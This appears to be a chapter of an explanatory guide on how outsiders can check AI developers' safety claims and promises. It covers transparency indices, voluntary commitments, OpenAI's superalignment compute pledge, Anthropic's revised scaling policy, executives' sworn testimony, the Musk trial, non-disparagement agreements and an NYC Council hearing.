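Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research its models lead. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the research, the index and the ratings all came from the company.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model leads 10% of the research, and that the rating model correctly counts all of this work but also wrongly counts 5% of the rest. The index would be 14.5%. If the company switched to a rating model that wrongly counted 15% of the rest, the index would rise to 23.5% although the research had not changed. To rule out a false increase like this, a company can keep the same rating model or re-rate old work with the new one.

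A company may have reasons to prefer either a high or a low figure for automation. Rapid automation may impress investors and support calls for regulation, but it also makes it harder to argue that the company has not reached a danger threshold. To check the figure independently, people could rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings, then publish how often their ratings match the model's.

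Wan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their own methods. They built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search for disclosures by the six companies that had not written reports, one of which was Anthropic. On average, the agent found information the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information the team had found on eight. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so the researchers reviewed everything it found.

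### Frank companies and vague ones

Neither index establishes whether a company's statements are true. The Future of Life Institute writes that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation. A company that invented a convincing test result could receive the same credit as one that ran the test.

A frank company can also look worse than a vague one. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside tests related to its internal use of a model, and it said that the testers had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks before using a model widely inside the company. The other developers may do the same or worse, but they had told the panel nothing about it that the panel could criticise. OpenAI still shared the highest grade for risk assessment, so its candour doesn't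 seem to have hurt its grade much.

Transparency scores that count disclosures usually give a company a point for describing a practice clearly, whether the practice is good or bad. This rewards companies for being frank, but a careless company that documents its practices thoroughly can score as well as a careful one.

The institute accepts that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. It therefore chooses indicators on which it can find meaningful differences, and considers news reports, benchmark results and the survey alongside the companies' own documents. It also hopes that public grades will press companies to improve. Wan and colleagues tightened their rules so that companies no longer earn points for statements too vague to be useful. They also ask for code and prompts, which would let others check the results.

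Companies object that some disclosures would weaken their security. Wan and colleagues agree that there are trade-offs but found that eight of the 13 companies had described how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers believe companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

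The evidence behind a score is more useful than the total for judging a particular safety claim. Wan and colleagues publish a report on each company, and the institute publishes the sheets its experts graded. A reader can look up the relevant test in these documents, see what the company disclosed about it, and ask the company for whatever is missing.

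## Comparing AI developers' promises with what they did

A well-written safety framework shows what a developer has promised, but outsiders still have to check whether the developer kept its promises. This can be easier than checking whether a model is safe, because the promises are in a dated document and some of the promised actions are public.

### Turning a promise into a test

The checker starts with the exact wording in force on a given date, since news reports often shorten promises. The checker then decides what would count as keeping the promise, ideally before looking at any evidence, to avoid bending the standard for a company they already like or distrust. The last step is to look for public evidence, such as documents, release dates and staff accounts. Outsiders can start recording the wording and evidence now for newer promises, including the September 2026 pledges to embed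 outside evaluators and that month's White House accord.

A search for evidence that a company kept a promise often finds nothing. This counts more heavily against the company if keeping the promise would probably have produced evidence that outsiders could find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a company is equally likely to have kept or broken a promise, and that companies never publish false evidence of having kept one. If the promise concerns internal security, perhaps 30% of the companies that keep it describe their measures publicly. Finding nothing then lowers the reader's belief that the company kept its promise from 50% to 41%. If the promise is to publish a report, and the reader would find an existing report 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that belief from 50% to about 5%.

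Companies can also break promises in ways that outsiders have little chance of noticing unless the company discloses them. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four areas where it had fallen short of the letter of its own framework in the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk.

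### The White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments, which included testing their models for dangers, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model.

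In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. A company earned a point for an indicator only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributed many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments.

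The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
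| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The highest average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

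Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, but their average score is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, because they count Palantir's score as 0% in one place and 100% in the other. It is the lowest average either way, and at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Those companies may still have protected their weights, since only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, and a company may keep its security measures private to avoid helping thieves. Some of the signatories also develop few models of their own.

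The low score for rewarding people who report flaws is harder to excuse, because outsiders can't respond to a reward they haven't heard of.

High scores have limits too. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also disagreed with some companies' claims about themselves. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that was not already public.

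The scores also can't show how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for instance, but they had a commercial reason to do so anyway.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the next major set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

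METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists companies that have published a framework. In March 2025, a few weeks after the French summit, it included ten of the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was a draft. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were missing. Four more companies had joined the original signatories by then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published policies, including some from companies outside the original 16.

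The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard and concluded that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of the promise. METR's list records only whether a framework exists, so a company can appear on it even if its framework omits something the company promised to include.

The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had signed at Seoul, so both had missed the deadline by more than a year. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the 16 signatories.

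### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The company promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Later news reports often shortened this to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which is a larger promise because the company kept acquiring more. If its total had doubled, the promised amount would have been 10% of the new total.

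The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and Sharon Goldman (2024) in Fortune cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised resources. OODA Loop carried a similar account from a person on the team, who said OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team's share was about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

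OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the reports. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but this does not answer the question about computing power.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI broke its promise, but it is less conclusive than the number of articles implies. Quartz only repeated Fortune's report, and the other accounts may come from some of the same few people. The promise also set a total over four years with no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could argue in May 2024 that it had more than three years left to deliver. Dissolving the team makes that defence much weaker, but only OpenAI's records of who used its computers could settle the matter.

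### Google's late model card

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned timing, and most of the dates are public. According to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google let anyone use an experimental version for free on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about its safety tests. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card, Google's name for a system card, because the company considered the release "experimental". A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

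Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Google wrote in the card that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and a longer report appeared in late June. When Fortune asked about the delay, Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

Google's late report could still satisfy the wording of the White House commitments, which required public reports on powerful new models but set no deadline. But these reports are meant to inform people who use the model, and for three weeks anyone could use Google's model without one. Google called the release experimental, but that didn't change who was exposed to the risk. The newsletter Transformer contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had published system cards, though OpenAI had also been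 weeks late with the card for its Deep Research model.

The late card does not show that Google skipped its tests, but it also matters when outsiders tested the model. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But it told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. Both statements can be true, but tests that start after a release can't inform the decision to release.

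### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic changed its promise openly. In the first version of its framework, as quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

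That pledge already had an exception in a footnote, so it was less firm than someone who knew it only from headlines would have thought. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to delay development or deployment if necessary in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every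 competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures. Neither promise applies if a competitor with such a model lacks strong safety measures.

Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told Time, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

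In April, after readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the statement doesn't replace the pledge. Anthropic went slightly further in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), writing that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi thought Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but he preferred this to the company silently breaking them later or quietly changing the policy just before a release. The distinction is fair, because a company that withdraws a promise before breaking it has not deceived anyone who reads the new version. But people who relied on the promise, perhaps in deciding to work for Anthropic or to leave AI companies unregulated, have still lost something.

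Anthropic's rewritten policy also looks hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model above the company's own risk thresholds. Anthropic had said that its 2025 policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments, and Freshfields' summary of them mentions no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could answer that each signatory sets its own thresholds, but the commitment means very little if a company can change them at will.

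### Evidence from other industries

Two studies of older industries suggest that signing a voluntary promise may be poor evidence of good behaviour. The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but in its early years the programme had no independent checks or explicit penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic-release reports that US law requires plants to file. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

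In 2019, the heads of 181 large US companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group, committing to serve workers, communities and other groups as well as shareholders. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than other companies in the same industries, and had paid more in penalties.

Neither result proves that signing made companies worse. Companies with bad records may be more likely to sign because they have more reason to seek a better reputation. If so, a signature should slightly lower an outsider's confidence in a company, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of good conduct.

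The AI results seem to point the other way. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. But Wang and colleagues scored what companies had published about themselves, whereas the other two studies relied on legally required reports and penalties. A study of chemical companies' own brochures might well have rated Responsible Care members above non-members. Outsiders have no comparable record of how AI developers behave, so they can't tell whether the early signatories act more responsibly or just document their work better.

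### Honest revision or retreat

Companies should sometimes change their policies as they learn more. Anthropic wrote its first framework in 2023, when language models were essentially chatbots, and keeping every rule from it would make little sense now that models carry out long tasks on their own. Companies can also have worse reasons for loosening a rule, including cost, competition and legal risk. A company's own framework can create legal risk, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex.

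Four signs can help outsiders tell learning from retreat, and the table applies them to Anthropic's framework.

| Sign | Points towards learning | Points towards retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the rule binds | Anthropic says it dropped the pledge before reaching the levels where it might have been unable to comply | It announced the new policy on the day it took effect |
| A stated reason | It gave detailed reasons and admitted that parts of its original plan had failed | The change also suits its commercial interests |
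| A visible version history | It keeps every version since 2023 online, several with the changes marked | It provides no marked-up comparison for the 2026 rewrite, the largest change |
| Changes that sometimes tighten | In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, request external reviews and approve the reviewers | In July it stopped guaranteeing all regular-clearance staff fully unredacted risk reports, and now guarantees them to at least 200 employees |

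Advance notice matters most, because a company that wants to escape a rule has the strongest reason to change it just before the rule would constrain it. By this test, a small edit in May 2025 looks worse than the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more capable models so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that handle model weights. It first applied the standard later that month. Anthropic called the revision minor and said that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risks the standard addressed. That may be right, but the timing gives outsiders reason to examine the explanation closely.

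In 2024, Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The company said the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That is plausible, but the change loosened a rule the company had just failed to meet.

Outsiders should also consider how much each new commitment requires the company to change what it does, since several small improvements can't make up for one large concession. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic required itself to disclose when it redacts a public risk report, but noted that its previous report already met this standard.

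A developer can revise a rule and still be bound by it. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July 2026. The July wording excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress is not accelerating. In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached the threshold, which is some evidence that the revisions were not just a way to escape the rule.

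In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic retreated from its pledge after learning that keeping it might mean pausing while competitors continued, which it decided not to promise. Its reasons deserve consideration, but outsiders can no longer count on it to pause alone. Developers could make such changes easier to judge by publishing them a fixed period in advance and applying the old rules to any model already in training.

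## Executives' testimony, insiders and court records

Only OpenAI's internal records could settle whether the company gave its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Courts can sometimes obtain such records, and both courts and legislatures can make executives answer questions under oath. People who have left a company can also describe what they saw there. OpenAI's leaders have faced all of this since 2023, so their case is a good test of how far outsiders can check what executives say.

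### What an oath adds

Under US federal law, witnesses commit perjury if they say something material under oath that they do not believe is true. A statement is material if it could influence the body that hears it. The maximum federal sentence is five years in prison, and New York allows up to seven for material false testimony. An oath therefore adds a risk of punishment for lying but not for telling the truth, as a costly signal requires. The added risk is smaller than the maximum sentence suggests, because a prosecutor has to prove what the witness believed.

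An answer can also mislead without being perjury. *Bronston v. United States* (1973) concerned a film producer who was questioned under oath after his company went bankrupt. When a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he truthfully answered that the company had had one for about six months, but did not mention that he had once had one himself. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and pressed him.

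The table applies the rule to some invented answers.

| Answer under oath | When it would be perjury | A useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| "We finished the tests before release" | The witness knew that they had not | On what date, and on which version? |
| "The chance of a disaster is very small" | The witness privately thought otherwise | Who estimated it, and how? |
| "We take safety extremely seriously" | Almost never, because it is too vague | What have you delayed or cancelled for safety? |
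| "I don't know" | The witness did know | Who at the company does? |

An executive who unknowingly repeats a mistake made by the company's staff does not commit perjury. An oath adds the most credibility when the testimony is about a fact that the witness knew personally and that others can check later.

### Altman's statement about equity

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI.

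Three years later, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, Altman confirmed that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through the start-up incubator Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate. Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake, and his lawyers filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination, Tech Brew reported.

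Later in 2023, well before the trial, OpenAI wrote on its website that Altman held no equity directly and that his only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment in the company. Someone determined to hide the interest is unlikely to have allowed this disclosure, but senators did not have the information at the hearing.

Altman's answer was arguably true in a narrow sense, since owning part of a fund is different from owning shares in the companies it invests in. But it suggested to listeners that he would gain nothing if OpenAI became more valuable. Kennedy could have removed the ambiguity by asking whether Altman had any direct or indirect financial interest in OpenAI. The jury in Musk's case did not have to decide whether the answer was false.

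### The 2023 board and the law firm's review

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

Outsiders then had a serious accusation from people well placed to know, but no evidence they could check. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI had earlier said Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary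 and that he had no financial interest in it.

Before Toner's interview, the new board had commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal, that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that concerns about product safety or security had not prompted the decision. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, repeated that finding in reply to Toner.

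The published conclusion leaves open whether Altman misled the board. It fits both his account and Toner's, because conduct can destroy a board's trust without obliging it to dismiss anyone. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders can't see which of his statements the lawyers examined or what they concluded about them. The company had also chosen the investigator, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, and had already reinstated Altman. None of this shows that the lawyers were lenient, but it gives outsiders less reason to rely on a summary alone.

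### What the Musk trial added

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying the organisation's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. By then he had founded a competitor, xAI. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

The trial turned several accusations against Altman into sworn evidence. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo listed four former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and former directors Toner and Tasha McCauley. Murati said Altman told different people contradictory things, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

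Altman told the court that he disagreed with his former colleagues and was not aware of what they had said. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and said he had disclosed his conflicts of interest and recused himself where appropriate. He attributed his 2023 dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Quartz (2026) reported that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the board had offered little justification.

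The four accounts are good evidence that people who worked closely with Altman felt deceived, but they are not fully independent. In a sworn pretrial deposition, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He said much of the material came from Murati, and conceded he had known some of it only second-hand. An error of Murati's could therefore have influenced the directors as well. Some of the four may also have had an interest in the outcome, because Murati and Sutskever had founded rival AI companies and the former directors had a controversial decision to defend. Altman also had an interest, since his reputation and job were at stake.

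Readers also need to be careful about exact words in news reports, because accounts of the same testimony can differ in ways that only the official transcript can settle. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman said "I think so" when Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy. Quartz reported that he said "I believe so", then quickly changed his answer to an unqualified yes. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Molo reminded jurors in his closing argument that Altman had not given an unqualified yes. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* quotes Altman as acknowledging that he had "told the occasional lie", but The Mendocino Voice's much longer account of the cross-examination includes no such admission.

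Documents written before a dispute can be better evidence than testimony, because the writers weren't preparing for a trial. Molo showed Altman a 2017 message in which Brockman and Sutskever told him they had not trusted his judgements during negotiations over OpenAI's structure. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) noted that the case also made Brockman's work journals public. Lawyers still choose which documents to show a jury, so a damaging passage may look different in context.

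The jury did not decide most of these questions. After three weeks of trial, its nine members unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said he would appeal. SFist reported that an antitrust part of the case remained unresolved.

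| Question | Allegation | Sworn evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Altman mislead the Senate about equity? | Molo suggested that he did | Altman confirmed an indirect interest | None at the trial |
| Did he mislead OpenAI's board? | The 2023 board said he was not consistently candid | Former colleagues said he deceived people; he disagreed | WilmerHale found a loss of trust that did not require his removal |
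| Did OpenAI's leaders betray its charitable purpose? | Musk's lawsuit | Musk and Altman gave conflicting accounts | Musk sued too late; no ruling on the merits |

The verdict does not prove that Altman was honest, and the testimony does not prove that he lied to the board.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

In May 2024, outsiders could compare one of Altman's statements with company documents within days. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

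Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called this embarrassing, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Four days later, Piper published details from leaked documents. They included papers Altman had signed in 2023 for the company that managed employees' equity. These papers gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel the equity or stop people selling it. Other senior executives had signed exit documents, and OpenAI had given some leavers only a week to decide. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised and said the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

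The claims in Altman's reply need separate checks. The leaked documents did not contradict his statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity. But that statement did not answer the main complaint, because a power to cancel equity can frighten people into silence even if the company never uses it. Former employees could see whether OpenAI kept his promise about the future.

His claim not to have known is the hardest to judge. His signature proves that he had the chance to know, which makes the claim less believable. It doesn't prove that he had read the clause, because chief executives sign long legal documents on their lawyers' advice. To show that he knew, outsiders would need something like an email in which he discussed the clause.

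OpenAI then told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity and that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, unless those terms were mutual. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and seek permission before taking information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The same month, McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said that the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns.

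If former employees stood to lose most of their savings by criticising OpenAI, the fact that few had done so gave outsiders little reason to think the rest had no criticisms.

### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, company representatives testified under oath at a New York City Council hearing on the dangers of AI. The hearing lasted nearly ten hours, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. Council speaker Julie Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reported. Meta had confirmed in late September that it would take part. Elon Musk's AI company, by then part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, did not attend despite a subpoena, the first Menin had issued as speaker,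 according to Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*.

Menin asked the witnesses to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. The answers below come from Diario Libre's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026), except OpenAI's, which comes from the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026).

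| Company | Witness | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team | The company has worked on quantifying risks for four years and publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are, but the process is intricate |
| Google | Alice Friend, a policy director | Science does not yet offer a rigorous enough basis for precise probabilities of some catastrophic risks |
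| Meta | Shane Cahill, a policy director | He did not want to be imprecise |
| OpenAI | Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations | "I don't know", and the figure does not matter because even 1% would be unacceptable |

Menin called Dwyer's answer "flippant at best" and concluded that no company there could quantify the risk. Readers can infer bad news from silence only when the speaker has the information. Nobody has an established method for calculating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the answers don't show that the companies were hiding a figure. A witness who answered "2%" would have been giving an opinion, and the oath would have guaranteed at most that it was sincere. But the answers do confirm that companies release models without a precise estimate of the worst risk.

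Dwyer also told the council that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Outsiders can ask OpenAI to publish that case for its next model. But unless someone else judges the case, OpenAI will decide for itself whether it is strong enough.

Menin got closer to a checkable answer when she asked the companies to commit not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by a third party they had not chosen. Diario Libre reported that they avoided an unequivocal commitment. Dwyer said that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe, that its evaluations involved outsiders and the US and UK governments, and that it had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. This leaves the decision with OpenAI, while Menin had asked whether someone else's negative result would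 bind it. A company can have good reasons to refuse, since a badly designed test could block a safe model, but outsiders now know that none of the four clearly agreed.

SpaceXAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, to testify on 16 October, after the council threatened to go to court. Devin Kim, a former employee, alleged that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. Castillo Madrid testified that she was unaware of his dismissal and allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Menin showed that Grok could generate a sexualised image of her within seconds, and Castillo Madrid answered that the safety team could investigate. Menin called SpaceXAI's testimony not credible, Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX* reported.

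Castillo Madrid may well have been telling the truth about what she knew, but a company can limit what a hearing learns by choosing a witness who doesn't handle the matter in question. In US civil courts, Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure partly remedies this by requiring an organisation to prepare its witness to testify about what the organisation knows or can reasonably find out. A legislature could send its topics in advance, ask for similar preparation and request more senior witnesses. None of the witnesses the companies sent to New York was a chief executive. In August, members of Congress sent a letter asking the speaker of the House to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

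### What former staff can and cannot tell outsiders

AI developers' staff see test results, deadlines and internal arguments that the companies don't publish, so they could expose false safety claims, as employees exposed many of the American corporate frauds. Several former employees spoke at the New York hearing. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic, called the industry's approach "extremely reckless" and said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that companies may be building an adversary of their own. Kokotajlo called for more transparency and slower development.

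In such statements, former staff combine things they are well placed to know with things they are not. Coxon can report how Anthropic handled a problem he worked on, but his forecast for humanity depends on future technology and politics, which working at Anthropic gives him only a limited advantage in predicting. Experts with similar access disagree widely about such forecasts.

Kim told the council that SpaceXAI had a technical staff of 200 in his time there, and that just three of them did safety training for its AI. The company could confirm or dispute this with a staff list, though both sides would first have to agree on a date and on who counts. Outsiders can ask other former witnesses for similarly checkable details, such as the name of a test or the day of a decision, and whether they saw the events firsthand.

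Former employees have motives too. Someone who was dismissed may want revenge or compensation, and someone who has joined a competitor may benefit from the old employer's embarrassment. Others have given something up. Few people would forfeit so much money to say something they didn't believe, so Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity is good evidence that he was sincere, though much weaker evidence that he was right.

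Outsiders should also consider how many people never complained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of quitting and publicly calling the company reckless if the developer is careful, and a 0.5% chance if it is careless. With 4,000 employees, a careful developer has a 98% chance of at least one such departure in a year, and a careless one is almost certain to have one. Learning that at least one occurred therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02 in favor of carelessness. The number of departures is more informative, since the careful developer would average four a year and the careless one 20. Departures from a small team can also be stronger evidence. For a safety team of 50 with the same rates, the chance of at least one is 5% at the careful developer and 22% at the careless one, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5.

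These figures are based on the assumption that each person decides independently whether to leave. If colleagues persuade each other to leave, several departures may reflect one person's judgement, much as Sutskever's memo reflected Murati's. Current employees who defend the company are not neutral either, since it pays them and they often own part of it.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but an AI company can take a serious risk without breaking any law. A group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against risk-related criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

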